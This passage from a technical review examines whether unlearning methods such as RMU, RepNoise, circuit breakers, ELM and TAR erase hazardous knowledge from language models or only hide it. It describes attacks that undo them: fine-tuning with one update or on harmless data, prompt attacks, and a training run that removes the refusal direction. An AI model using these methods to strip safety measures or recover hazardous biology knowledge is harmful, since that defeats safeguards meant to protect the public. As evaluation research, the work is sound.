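A model also stores information in its token embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer. The embedding of "Hogwarts" already has something in common with that of "wand". In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue that methods which edit only the feed-forward blocks miss this information. They add EMBER, which splits the embeddings into shared components and subtracts those tied to the target concept, changing the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

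On Gemma-2-2B, averaged over 18 concepts, adding EMBER to RMU lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the concept from 43.4% to 29.9% and raised accuracy on similar subjects from 72.4% to 80.8%. Adding EMBER to CRISP lowered accuracy on the concept from 32.9% to 29.2% and raised accuracy on similar subjects from 70.9% to 82.0%. Suslik and colleagues suggest that methods that ignore the embeddings have to compensate by editing the rest of the model more heavily.

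They also asked each question in two formats. After RMU alone, Gemma answered 7.3% of the open-ended questions correctly. When the same questions came with four options, it chose the right answer 43.4% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so it could often pick out an answer that it no longer produced. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results for PISCES come from open-ended questions, so they don't rule out that the edited models could also pick out correct answers from a list.

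## Do these methods remove information or only put it out of reach?

Suslik and colleagues found that after RMU, a model can often pick out a right answer that it no longer produces when asked an open-ended question. At least some of the knowledge must therefore still be in the model. Test scores can't show how much, because a model answers wrongly whether it has lost a fact or just can't access it.

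Rosati and colleagues claim that RepNoise removes information about harmful text from the activations at every layer. Zou and colleagues have a weaker goal. They mainly want to take away the model's ability to produce harmful output, which only requires that the later layers can't use the harmful states. The alternative to removal is suppression, where the information stays in the model and training only cuts the route from it to the output. An attacker who can retrain a suppressed model may need much less training to rebuild a route than to teach the subject again.

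Information can remain in the activations on a given text or in the weights. A fact in the weights appears in the activations only if the model retrieves it while processing that text.

### Turning every activation by 90 degrees

The rerouting loss is zero once each new activation on harmful text is at a right angle to the old one. If activations had only two numbers, training could achieve this by rotating every harmful activation by 90 degrees, so that $(a,b)$ becomes $(-b,a)$. For example, (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), and their dot product is −12 + 12 = 0. The dot product is zero for every other activation too, so the loss is zero on the whole forget set.

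But rotating the activations back by 90 degrees restores each one exactly, so the mutual information between activations and texts is unchanged. The distances between activations are also unchanged, so two texts that were easy to tell apart still are.

The argument also works in 4,096 dimensions: group the numbers into 2,048 pairs and turn each pair. If $J$ is the matrix that does this, then for every activation $x$

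$$x^\top Jx=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad J^{-1}=-J$$

If the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, it outputs nonsense when given $Jx$ instead of $x$. Replacing $W$ with $WJ^{-1}$ restores the original output, because $WJ^{-1}Jx = Wx$.

In a real model, training would have to turn only some of the activations, because the retain term holds those on harmless text in place. Anyone who wanted to undo the turn would have to know which activations to turn back. That is probably not hard, since Zou and colleagues point out that one can tell from the activations when a circuit breaker has triggered.

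A loss of zero is therefore compatible with keeping all the information. But training, which adjusts small LoRA additions for 150 steps, may not find something like a rotation. The result could well be messier and lose information.

#### What the activations do in practice

Zou and colleagues gave models the opening words of a harmful answer and compared the activations with and without circuit-breaker training. The activations did not change substantially at layer 5, as they expected, because the loss acts on layers 10 and 20. From layer 10 on, the cosine similarity between old and new activations dropped sharply while the model was still processing the supplied words. The norm of the activations also grew, though for one prompt the increase was clear at layer 20 but not at layer 10.

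When the experimenters disguised a key word with hyphens, Mistral's circuit breaker triggered only after the model had started writing. The cosines fell slightly, but the activations in later layers became much longer. So the answer can apparently break down even when the activations keep much of their original direction, although these plots cover only a few prompts.

A pure rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so the trained models must also be doing something else that makes activations longer. Activations can grow longer without losing information. Suppose training adds (0, 100) to every harmful activation, so that (3, 4) becomes (3, 104) and (4, 3) becomes (4, 103). Llama and Mistral models rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it. Scaled to length 1, the two original vectors are 0.28 apart and the new ones only 0.01 apart. The next layer can hardly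 distinguish the new ones, but subtracting (0, 100) before the rescaling would recover both originals exactly.

### Noise in aggregate

RepNoise instead pushes activations on harmful text toward Gaussian noise. If a model were trained to map each of 10,000 harmful texts to a different vector drawn from a Gaussian, the activations together would be a perfect sample of noise, but each one would still identify its text. If the texts were equally likely, the mutual information between text and activation would be $\log_2 10{,}000\approx13.3$ bits, the maximum possible.

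This does not refute the noise term as Rosati and colleagues define it. Their formula compares the noise with $p(Z\mid X)$, the distribution of activations for a given text. If that distribution were standard Gaussian for every text, the activations would contain no information about the text.

An ordinary language model computes the same activations every time it reads the same text, so $p(Z\mid X)$ is a single point and its KL divergence from a Gaussian is infinite. The implementation instead uses MMD, which pools activations from different harmful texts before comparing them with noise. The average KL divergence has two parts, the mutual information and the overall distance from noise. MMD stands in only for the distance from noise and leaves out the mutual information, which is what the theorem is about.

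Information can also bypass the noised activations. Each layer adds its results to a running total that passes through the whole model. RepNoise acts on the output of each layer's feed-forward block before this addition, because afterwards the activations are too similar to those of the previous layer. The running total also contains the token embeddings and the results of the attention blocks, which the noise term does not act on directly.

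Rosati and colleagues formally define removal in terms of the harmful output $Y$ rather than the input. Removing information means lowering $I(Z;Y)$ until the activations no longer contain everything in the input that helps to predict $Y$. Even by this definition, the model in the example with 10,000 vectors has removed nothing, because an activation that identifies its text contains all the information in that text.

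A better reply is that information only matters if somebody can use it. In a normal model, similar questions have similar activations, so fine-tuning on one harmful answer also affects the answers to related questions. If every text had an arbitrary vector, an attacker would have to teach the model each answer separately. The ascent term also makes the attack harder by making harmful answers less likely at every layer. RepNoise only aims to make the attack impractical, and for that purpose, information that takes too much work to decode is effectively removed.

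But training could also satisfy the noise term in a much tidier way.

If one number in the activations follows a Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, subtracting 10 and halving the result gives a standard Gaussian. Similar texts still have similar activations after this change, and a single layer could reverse it. The loss is no lower for a solution that scrambles the activations than for this simple rescaling, so the reply needs support from measurements.

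### RepNoise, layer by layer

Rosati and colleagues think RepNoise works because it changes harmful representations in all layers, not just near the output. They compare it to a model trained with the ascent and stability terms but no noise term.

One measurement of RepNoise applies the model's final step, which turns activations into token probabilities, to the activations of every layer. Harmful text becomes less likely mostly in the last layers of the comparison model, but by a similar amount at every layer with RepNoise. However, RepNoise's ascent term trains the model on almost exactly this measurement, so the result partly just confirms that the training worked. A model whose activations had been rotated by 90 degrees could also score well, because the final step would decode them incorrectly at every layer.

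The layer-freezing experiment is more informative. Rosati and colleagues kept some layers fixed while they trained the defence, then ran the usual attacks. The table gives the harmfulness after each attack, along with the number of harmful examples and the learning rate used in the attack.

| Layers frozen during the defence | 1,000 examples, $3\times10^{-5}$ | 10,000 examples, $3\times10^{-5}$ | 1,000 examples, $6\times10^{-5}$ |
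|---|---|---|---|
| No defence at all | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Output matrix only | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

With layers 0–10 frozen, the defence gives no protection, and under the mildest attack the model is more harmful than with no defence at all. The number of frozen layers can't explain this, because freezing layers 20–31 makes almost no difference. Oddly, freezing only the last layer raises harmfulness to 0.67 in the middle column, while freezing layers 20–31, which should include that layer, raises it only to 0.13. This may be an accident of a single run, since RepNoise's results depend so much on the random seed.

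The experiment is good evidence that RepNoise does more than block harmful text near the output. But it doesn't show that the early layers lose information, because a defence that only rearranged their activations would also have to change those layers.

Rosati and colleagues also plotted last-layer activations along the two directions in which they vary most. Harmful texts were still separate from harmless ones along one direction, but the harmful texts were much closer to one another than in the other models. This is consistent with a loss of detail about individual texts, although the plot shows only two of 4,096 directions.

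### What probes find

Unlike the token-probability measurement, a probe trained on the edited activations can adapt to a rotation. Rosati and colleagues trained linear probes to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, using each layer's average activations for 15,000 question-and-answer pairs. The probes were significantly less accurate on an early version of RepNoise, which gave the ascent term a weight of 4, than on the original model.

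The main results come from a model trained with a weight of 0.001, which made it more resistant to attack. The probes' accuracy, averaged over layers, was only 0.003 lower on this model than on the original (p = 0.065), so it had kept nearly all the information that the probes could find. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that RepNoise works by removing information about harmfulness.

In fairness to RepNoise, these probes measure whether the activations distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. A model needs that distinction to refuse, and having it isn't the same as being able to write a harmful answer. In the detective novel example, such a probe might detect that a passage concerns the theft of the necklace without revealing whether the model knows who took it. Fine-tuning the original chat model on harmful data did not raise the probes' accuracy either. Rosati and colleagues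 conclude that this kind of attack relies on information about harmfulness that the model already has.

Gandikota and colleagues tested more directly whether the knowledge remained. Following a procedure from Li and colleagues, they trained linear probes on the activations of edited Zephyr-7B models as the models processed WMDP questions. With ELM and RMU, probe accuracy was close to chance at every layer, in both biology and computer security. With RepNoise, the probes could still recover some of the knowledge, especially in computer security, where the model's score on the questions had also fallen much less than with ELM or RMU. Gandikota and colleagues trained this RepNoise model themselves, using LoRA and the WMDP texts, so the result may not apply to the original version.

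Gandikota and colleagues also measured the length of the activations. On text from the forget set, ELM and RMU both produced abnormal lengths in the early layers. With ELM, the lengths returned to normal in the middle layers, but with RMU they stayed abnormal through the later ones. The researchers suspect this is why RMU's text is less fluent. RepNoise changed the lengths very little.

#### What a failed probe leaves open

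If RMU or ELM had only rotated the activations, a newly trained probe should have found the answers. Such probes scored near chance, which is evidence against that explanation for these two methods but far from proof that the knowledge is gone.

A linear probe can miss information that a more complicated classifier would find, as the LEACE example showed. It can also fail for lack of data. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, while each Zephyr-7B activation contains 4,096 numbers, so a probe could easily fit accidental patterns in its training questions.

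The most serious limitation is that probes read activations, not weights. Suppose a model stores a fact about a virus in layer 15 and retrieves it when the activations from layer 14 represent that virus. If training scrambles the activations at layer 7, the model never retrieves the fact and no probe at a later layer can find it, even though the weights in layer 15 may be unchanged. Suppressing the fact early in the model therefore gives the same probe results as removing it.

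Prompting experiments suggest that edited models can retain knowledge they seem to have lost. Diamant and colleagues roughly doubled an ELM model's biology score by changing only the prompt. Some prompts included solved questions, which helped, but a model with no knowledge of the subject would be unlikely to gain that much. Gandikota and colleagues themselves warn that an edited model could retain harmful knowledge that their tests don't detect, which could give people a false sense of security.

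A successful probe is easier to interpret, because it shows that the activations contain something correlated with the label. But the model may not use it, and the correlation may be accidental, as Rosati and colleagues caution.

### Unlearning that changes other behaviour

RMU's random target has no particular meaning. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, replaced it with directions that do have one. To find a direction for truthfulness, for example, they trained a probe to separate true answers from false ones and used its weights, scaled to length 1, as the vector $v$. The forget term was then

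$$\mathbb E_{x_F}\,\big\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_F)-\big(h_{\text{old}}(x_F)+c\,v\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

The models lost much of their WMDP accuracy after training with the usual forget and retain sets, and their behaviour on unrelated tasks changed in the direction the experimenters had chosen.

| Model and direction | Behaviour measured | Original (%) | Random direction (%) | Chosen direction (%) | WMDP, original → chosen direction (%) |
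|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, truthfulness | Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 55.0 | 55.9 | 62.3 | 54.4 → 28.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, naming capitals | Giving a country's capital without being told the task | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 | 54.4 → 27.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal | Refusing harmless instructions | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 58.7 → 31.8 |

The opposite operation trains the model to remove the component along $v$ from its activations on the forget set. When $v$ was the refusal direction, Llama-3's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 98.1% to 1.9%, and its WMDP score fell to 38.4%. A developer could therefore lower a model's score on hazardous knowledge and disable its refusals in the same training run.

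This loss brings WMDP scores close to chance, much as RMU does, even though its target removes no information. The target is the original activation plus a fixed vector $c\,v$, so if a model matched it perfectly, subtracting $c\,v$ would recover the original activation at that layer.

Training doesn't match the target perfectly, so some information may be lost by accident. With a random direction, the cosine between old and new activations on Zephyr-7B was 0.11. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original activation, this cosine means it is about nine times as long. An error that is small compared with the added vector could then still erase most of the original activation.

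The opposite operation is harder to explain as removing information, because it targets only one direction out of 4,096, and that direction concerns refusal or truthfulness rather than viruses or computer security. Removing the truthfulness direction still lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP score from 54.4% to 32.9%, while removing a random direction lowered it only to 50.2%. MMLU, which measures general ability, also fell from 58.4% to 52.0%, so part of the WMDP drop may reflect a general loss of ability.

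Dang and colleagues describe the added vector as flooding the activations with a signal that obscures the knowledge. They acknowledge that their methods may only be "superficial masking" and do not claim to erase anything from the weights.

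## What a relearning test can show

Relearning attacks change the weights, so they can recover knowledge that probes and prompts miss. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) gives an example with Yi-6B, a small open model that scored 0 on the forgotten material after unlearning by gradient ascent. Paraphrased questions, a jailbreak prompt and five worked examples did not bring the answers back. After a relearning attack, the model scored 78.2, close to its 78.9 before unlearning.

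If a model scores higher after more training, it may have regained access to information already in its weights, or it may have learned the answers from the attacker's data.

### One score, two explanations

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. A model that knows $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest will on average score

$$k+\frac{100-k}{4}$$

The original model has learned 60 answers and scores 70%. After unlearning it scores 25%, and after a relearning attack it scores 61%, which corresponds to 48 learned answers.

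A final score of 61% can arise in two ways. The attacker may have trained on facts that don't help with these 100 questions, in which case the 48 answers must have been in the weights all along. Or unlearning may have deleted all 60 answers, and the attacker then trained on documents that state 48 of them.

To distinguish the cases, one can run the same attack on a control, a model that never knew the subject.

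| Attack data | Unlearned model after the attack | Control after the attack | Answers that new learning can't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated facts | 61% | 25% | 48 |
| Documents that state the answers | 61% | 61% | 0 |

The second row doesn't prove that the knowledge was gone, because the documents would have produced much the same score whether or not it was. If the control had reached 43%, it would have learned 24 answers, so new learning could explain up to half of the 48.

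Counting the training steps the attack takes doesn't solve the problem. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that there is no reliable baseline for how many steps would indicate removal. A method that aims to slow fine-tuning, such as RepNoise, could also delay relearning without removing the knowledge.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

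Deeb and Roger's own test keeps the answers out of the attacker's data. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the final weights should look the same, apart from randomness in training, as they would if the true answer were 1949. With $\theta$ for the original weights, $U$ for the unlearning method and $Y$ for the answer, the condition is

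$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

To estimate whether a method meets it, they collect facts that don't help a model guess one another, such as the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. They unlearn all the facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. If unlearning only suppressed the model's tendency to answer, retraining on some of the facts should restore the others too.

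They ran this mainly on Llama-3-8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. Three of their datasets cover facts from pretraining: dates of 20th-century events, MMLU questions and WMDP questions. They cut WMDP from 3,260 questions to 785, because many questions overlap or test a skill. Each attack used 628 facts for training and 157 for testing. Their measure of success is

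$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

Among models whose accuracy on the retain set had fallen by no more than 5%, the recovery rate after retraining was at least 88% for facts from pretraining, with every unlearning method. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU had cut accuracy on the retain set to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

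The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because it doesn't subtract guessing. In the example above, the rate would be 61/70, or 87%, although the model regained only 48 of the 60 answers it originally knew, or 80%. A model that regained nothing would still get 36% by guessing. Correcting for this doesn't change the conclusion that most of the knowledge evidently survived.

#### Checking the test itself

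The fourth dataset pairs invented names with random birth years, so learning some of the birth years can't help a model work out the others. A model that had never seen the dataset scored at most 31.2% on the test questions after the same retraining. This is a little above chance, probably because Deeb and Roger report the best result from several learning rates and epochs, which favours lucky runs.

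When Deeb and Roger first taught a model the birthdays and then unlearned them, retraining brought back most of the answers after RMU. After the other two methods, it brought back less than 35%, about what one would expect from a model that had lost the facts. They suspect that facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. If so, tests like TOFU, which teach the model invented facts before unlearning them, may overstate a method's effectiveness. An earlier version of the experiment had suggested the opposite because some names appeared twice with different birthdays, a mistake they found after a reviewer asked about duplicates.

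They also checked whether the test can find knowledge that is definitely there. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to only the second half, so the knowledge was still in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

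A low score after this test is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than a high score is that it remains. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the rest. The test also suits separate facts better than skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into parts that don't help with one another.

For the three datasets from pretraining, Deeb and Roger had no control model that lacked the knowledge, so they had to rely on the facts being independent of one another. Models pretrained on filtered data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), could serve as controls.

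Researchers who work on image generators can feasibly retrain a model without the forgotten images. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned models with retrained ones after 50 steps of relearning. Every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained model did on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of celebrities. Each result comes from a single run, but without the comparison one couldn't tell whether the celebrity images that came back had been newly learned during relearning.

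### Training on harmless text

Another way to keep the answers out of the attack is to train on text unrelated to the subject. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that if a model has really lost a capability, training on data with no information about it should not bring it back. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires only that the relearning data not directly give away the answers to the test questions.

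They applied this to the released RepNoise model with two sets of 100 harmless examples. One set trained the model to act as an absolutely obedient assistant. The other contained ordinary instructions chosen by an earlier method for finding harmless data that breaks safety training. Training on either set largely restored the model's tendency to answer harmful questions.

The rise in the harmfulness score after harmless training is strong evidence that RepNoise had not removed the model's ability to write harmful answers. It is weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge, because the score measures knowledge and willingness to comply together, and many harmful answers need only ordinary knowledge. The simplest explanation for the rise is that the model stopped refusing.

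Qi and colleagues ran a similar test on TAR (tamper attack resistance), a method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Its developers had used it to suppress bioweapons knowledge. Fine-tuning on harmless biology texts from TAR's retain set largely restored the model's WMDP score. This test does concern knowledge, but its texts are closer to the subject, so they might teach part of what WMDP covers. Measuring how much would require a control.

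#### Knowledge the test format hides

Even a WMDP score depends on the prompt format and scoring method as well as the knowledge in the model. The first released TAR model scored 24.0% in biology with the standard prompt. Adding only the beginning-of-text marker raised this to 39.8%. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o identify the chosen option from the full reply, accuracy exceeded 45%. The model therefore still contained many of the answers before any retraining.

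Some of the gain in a relearning test may therefore come from learning to answer in the expected format. Such a gain still counts as recovery, but it suggests the knowledge was easier to reach than the first score implied. A second version of TAR scored near 25% in every format, but it answered harmless biology questions with nonsense.

### How the attack's settings change the result

Qi and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much the published results for RepNoise and TAR depended on details of the test. They used the released models and began with the original code.

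RepNoise's original tests found strong resistance, but the attack always used its training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. The published scores were within the range of the five runs, so they were reproducible but not representative.

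The attack succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues used a standard training library. The original code had also trained on the question and on padding, the filler tokens that bring texts to equal length. The team also found that 75.3% of the test questions were in the sets used for the defence and the attack, which could have helped either one. With separate sets, the defended and undefended models again showed no significant difference after the attack.

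Fine-tuning undid TAR just as easily. Its developers had reported that two fine-tuning attacks failed completely and a third raised the WMDP biology score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of every attack scored above 60%, compared with 71.1% for the original model.

They also looked at why some attacks had failed. Training on the TAR model began with extremely large gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. A more gradual start avoided this, and the attack then succeeded reliably. TAR had made training unstable under some settings, which is an obstacle, but a small one for an attacker who notices it.

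#### Searching widely and reporting the worst case

The TAR paper reports the defence's average result against 28 attacks. Most of these attacks were variations on one approach, and only two used LoRA, which largely defeated the defence. Suppose a model scores 25% after each of 26 attacks and 60% after each of the other two. The average is 27.5%, but an attacker who tries all 28 gets a model that scores 60%. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case when making a claim about security.

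A relearning test that searches too few training settings can miss the ones that restore what a method removed. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods, and none prevented relearning once the search covered enough learning rates. At learning rates below $10^{-6}$, training had not converged after 510 steps, so a search limited to those rates would have made the methods look robust. Similarly, after an extensive search, Deeb and Roger retrained the released RepNoise model to the same accuracy as the retrained original model.

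The result also depends on the number of retraining steps. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained an unlearned model on two of five topics and tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Recovery tripled between 200 and 1,000 steps but remained low.

Searching for the best result tends to overstate accuracy, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's split of the facts but averages accuracy over several epochs before taking the highest value. Running the same search on the control model also helps, because luck raises its best score in the same way.

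#### What the attacked model can still do

A model can score near chance after an attack because it answers every question with nonsense, not because it resisted the attack. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) checks for this by measuring how much unlearning changed a model in general as well as on the forget set. The RMU model, which was mostly unchanged outside the forget set, regained 27 percentage points on WMDP under a modest attack. Some other models regained little because unlearning had broken them. The second version of TAR has some of the same problem. It scored 4.8% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

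How useful the model must remain after the attack depends on what the test is for. An attacker wants a model that can still explain and plan, so a high multiple-choice score isn't enough if the attack has ruined the model's writing. But if the test is only meant to show whether the knowledge was in the weights, correct answers about facts unrelated to those used in retraining are evidence that it was, even if the model can do little else.

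### Different starting points for the same method

Two groups can apply the same method to the same model and get very different results before any attack. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) unlearned biology from the chat version of Llama-3-8B, which Gandikota and colleagues had also used. The table gives both groups' scores in percent.

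| Method | WMDP biology, Gandikota and colleagues | WMDP biology, Che and colleagues | MMLU, Gandikota and colleagues | MMLU, Che and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.3 | 70 | 63.7 | 64 |
| RMU | 46.2 | 26 | 56.5 | 59 |
| RepNoise | 59.9 | 29 | 60.1 | 59 |
| ELM | 32.2 | 24 | 61.6 | 59 |

The original model scored about the same in both studies, so a difference in the test is unlikely to explain the gaps of 20 points for RMU and 31 points for RepNoise. Che and colleagues' RMU model had a lower WMDP score and a higher MMLU score than Gandikota and colleagues' model, so Che and colleagues did not simply trade general ability for stronger unlearning.

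Training data may account for part of the gap. Che and colleagues used 1,600 excerpts from biology papers and unlearned only biology, while Gandikota and colleagues' comparison also covered computer security. The training procedure also differed, at least for RepNoise. Che and colleagues retrained all the weights, as in the original method, while Gandikota and colleagues used LoRA when they applied RepNoise to Zephyr-7B.

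Tuning probably matters more for RMU, because it is sensitive to the length of its target vector and settings that work for one model can fail on another. Che and colleagues adjusted each method's settings to get strong unlearning by the end of training. Gandikota and Rosati also co-wrote the paper with Che, which makes it less likely that the methods were set up badly.

Che and colleagues also saved eight checkpoints of each model during training and reported the one with the best "unlearning score":

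$$S=\frac{(\text{fall in WMDP})-(\text{fall in utility})}{(\text{original WMDP})-(\text{chance})}$$

Utility is a weighted average in which MT-Bench counts for half, and MMLU and another exam make up the rest. For RMU, WMDP fell by 0.44 and utility by 0.06, so the score is 0.38/0.45, or 0.84. Choosing a checkpoint by this score favours a low WMDP score, which could widen the gap further. The two studies differ in data, procedure, tuning and checkpoint, so we can't tell from their results how much each difference contributes.

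These starting points can distort comparisons of relearning. If an attack brought both RMU models to 60%, one would gain 14 points and the other 34. The model with the smaller gain would look more resistant, but only because unlearning had removed less from it.

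## How rerouted, noised and erased models fare under relearning

Che and colleagues compared eight methods. Before any attack, the best checkpoint from each scored between 24% and 32% on WMDP biology, so these starting scores explain little of how the methods differ after an attack.

The methods include RR, RepNoise, ELM, RMU, TAR and RMU+LAT, which adds latent adversarial training to RMU. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. PB&J (PullBack & proJect) removes directions in the activations that matter a lot for the forget set but little for the retain set.

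### Eleven attacks on each model

Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Two used gradients to search for a string of tokens to add, and a third searched among strings to which the model assigned high probability. In the fourth, a second language model repeatedly rewrote an addition to the prompt, and in the fifth, the researchers wrote an introduction by hand. A string tuned to a single question might push a model toward the right letter without the knowledge needed to answer. Che and colleagues therefore required every attack to work across questions, and developed the prompts on 64 held-out questions.

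The other six attacks tampered with the model. Two altered its activations on the opening words of the prompt, either at the token embeddings or at layer 5. A third deleted the 15% of weights that contributed least (pruning). The last three were fine-tuning attacks: LoRA training on Wikipedia articles, LoRA training on biology papers, and training of all the weights on biology papers. Some of the biology runs used papers from the forget corpus and others used non-hazardous papers.

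The table gives WMDP biology scores in percent. An unlearning score of 1 would mean that the model fell to chance on WMDP and lost no general ability.

| Method | Trained with | Unlearning score | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.00 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RR | LoRA | 0.96 | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| ELM | LoRA | 0.95 | 24 | 38 | 71 |
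| PB&J | Full weights | 0.85 | 31 | 32 | 64 |
| RMU | Full weights, three layers | 0.84 | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RepNoise | Full weights | 0.78 | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| RMU+LAT | Full weights, three layers | 0.73 | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| Gradient difference | LoRA | 0.17 | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| TAR | Full weights | 0.09 | 28 | 29 | 36 |

RR has the highest unlearning score because its WMDP score fell by 44 points while its utility fell by about one, which gives (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45 = 0.96. TAR's WMDP score fell by 42 points, but its utility fell by about 38.

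After tampering, RR drops from first place to sixth, and ELM drops from a close second to last. ELM scores 71%, the same as the original model after tampering. With 1,273 questions, a score around 65% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the five methods between 64% and 67% are practically tied. RR is therefore not clearly worse than most of the others.

After correcting for guessing, the original model's accuracy is about 60%. Unlearning with RR reduced this to about 1%, and tampering raised it back to 55%. Tampering also raised accuracy from 5% to 53% after unlearning with RepNoise, and from 1% to 43% after RMU.

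#### Measuring each method against its own aim

RR did well against the attacker Zou and colleagues mainly had in mind, who can prompt the model but has no access to its weights. The best prompt attack raised the RR model's score by only two points, and such an attacker would have extracted almost nothing from it. RR's failure under fine-tuning matters for open-weight models and for claims that rerouting removes knowledge.

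The result is worse for RepNoise because it was designed to resist retraining. The best tampering attack gained 36 points, compared with one point for the best prompt attack. The test may not suit the method, because biology papers don't come with the paired refusals that Rosati and colleagues used. But careless implementation is an unlikely explanation, since Rosati co-authored the comparison.

Prompts raised ELM's score by 14 points, more than any other model's, which fits Diamant and colleagues' results. Che and colleagues dropped worked examples and translated questions because both consistently failed here, though Diamant and colleagues had included worked examples in some of their prompts.

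RMU held up better under tampering than any other method that left the model usable. Damage to the model may be part of the reason, since its MT-Bench score of 6.8 out of 10 was the lowest among the usable models (the original scored 7.8). An attacker could probably also get more than 57%, since Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge after RMU, though on different questions.

#### A possible effect of LoRA

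Che and colleagues followed each method's original implementation, so they trained RR, ELM and gradient difference with LoRA and the other methods without it. The three LoRA methods scored highest after tampering. Further training might cancel a small addition to the weights more easily than a change to the weights themselves.

This is only a guess, because the methods also differ in their losses. The size of the LoRA addition doesn't predict the result either. RR used the smallest, with rank 16, and recovered slightly less than ELM (rank 64) and gradient difference (rank 256). Separating the two effects would require training the same method both ways, which this comparison did not do. The gap between RR and RMU after tampering is therefore weak evidence that pushing activations toward a random target lasts longer than making them orthogonal to the original ones.

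### Sixteen steps, or one

Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning can easily undo these methods within 16 steps, each of which is one update of the weights. They write that all their fine-tuning runs used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but four of the nine runs in their list of settings used 400 examples and took 25 or 50 steps. Some of the highest scores may come from these longer runs, so the table alone doesn't show that 16 steps are enough to undo every method.

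The shortest run gives stronger evidence. A single update on 64 excerpts of at most 512 tokens each from non-hazardous biology papers raised the WMDP score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

After correcting for guessing, a gain of 25 points means the model can answer another third of the questions, or about 420 of the 1,273. If the model had learned these answers from the attack data, each excerpt would have had to supply six or seven of them, and the model would have had to learn them all in one update. Che and colleagues had no control model without the knowledge, but new learning can hardly explain a gain this large, so most of the recovered answers must have been in the weights before the attack.

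TAR was the exception, with its score rising by only 8 points, to 36%. Che and colleagues don't count this small increase as a success because the TAR model struggled to write fluent text and scored only 1.2 on MT-Bench. Elsewhere, they write that one fine-tuning run raised TAR's score by more than 10 points, which doesn't match their table.

The damage can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model trained with gradient difference was about equally damaged, with an MT-Bench score of 1.3, and still regained 42 points. TAR apparently also hinders short fine-tuning attacks in some other way, although Qi and colleagues' attacks got past it.

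Fine-tuning also takes far less computation than searching for a prompt, so an attacker who has the weights has little reason to search for one. By the researchers' count, the two gradient-guided searches ran the model between 2,560 and 25,600 times, while fine-tuning needed 1 to 16 forward passes and as many backward passes.

### Whether prompt attacks predict the result of retraining

Che and colleagues looked for patterns that would let a developer predict, from prompt tests alone, how a model would fare under retraining. They studied 65 models, made up of eight checkpoints from each of eight methods and one released TAR model.

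The prompt attacks' success rates were strongly correlated across models (0.78 to 0.97), so a model that resists one prompt attack will probably resist the others. Pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia followed much the same pattern, but fine-tuning on biology papers did not. Resistance to prompts is therefore weak evidence of resistance to retraining on relevant text, as the results for RR and RepNoise illustrate.

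A model that withstands fine-tuning will usually withstand prompts too, which is a safer inference than the reverse. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then used a prompt attack that the rest of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. A company that never releases its weights could therefore still learn something from testing its models with fine-tuning attacks.

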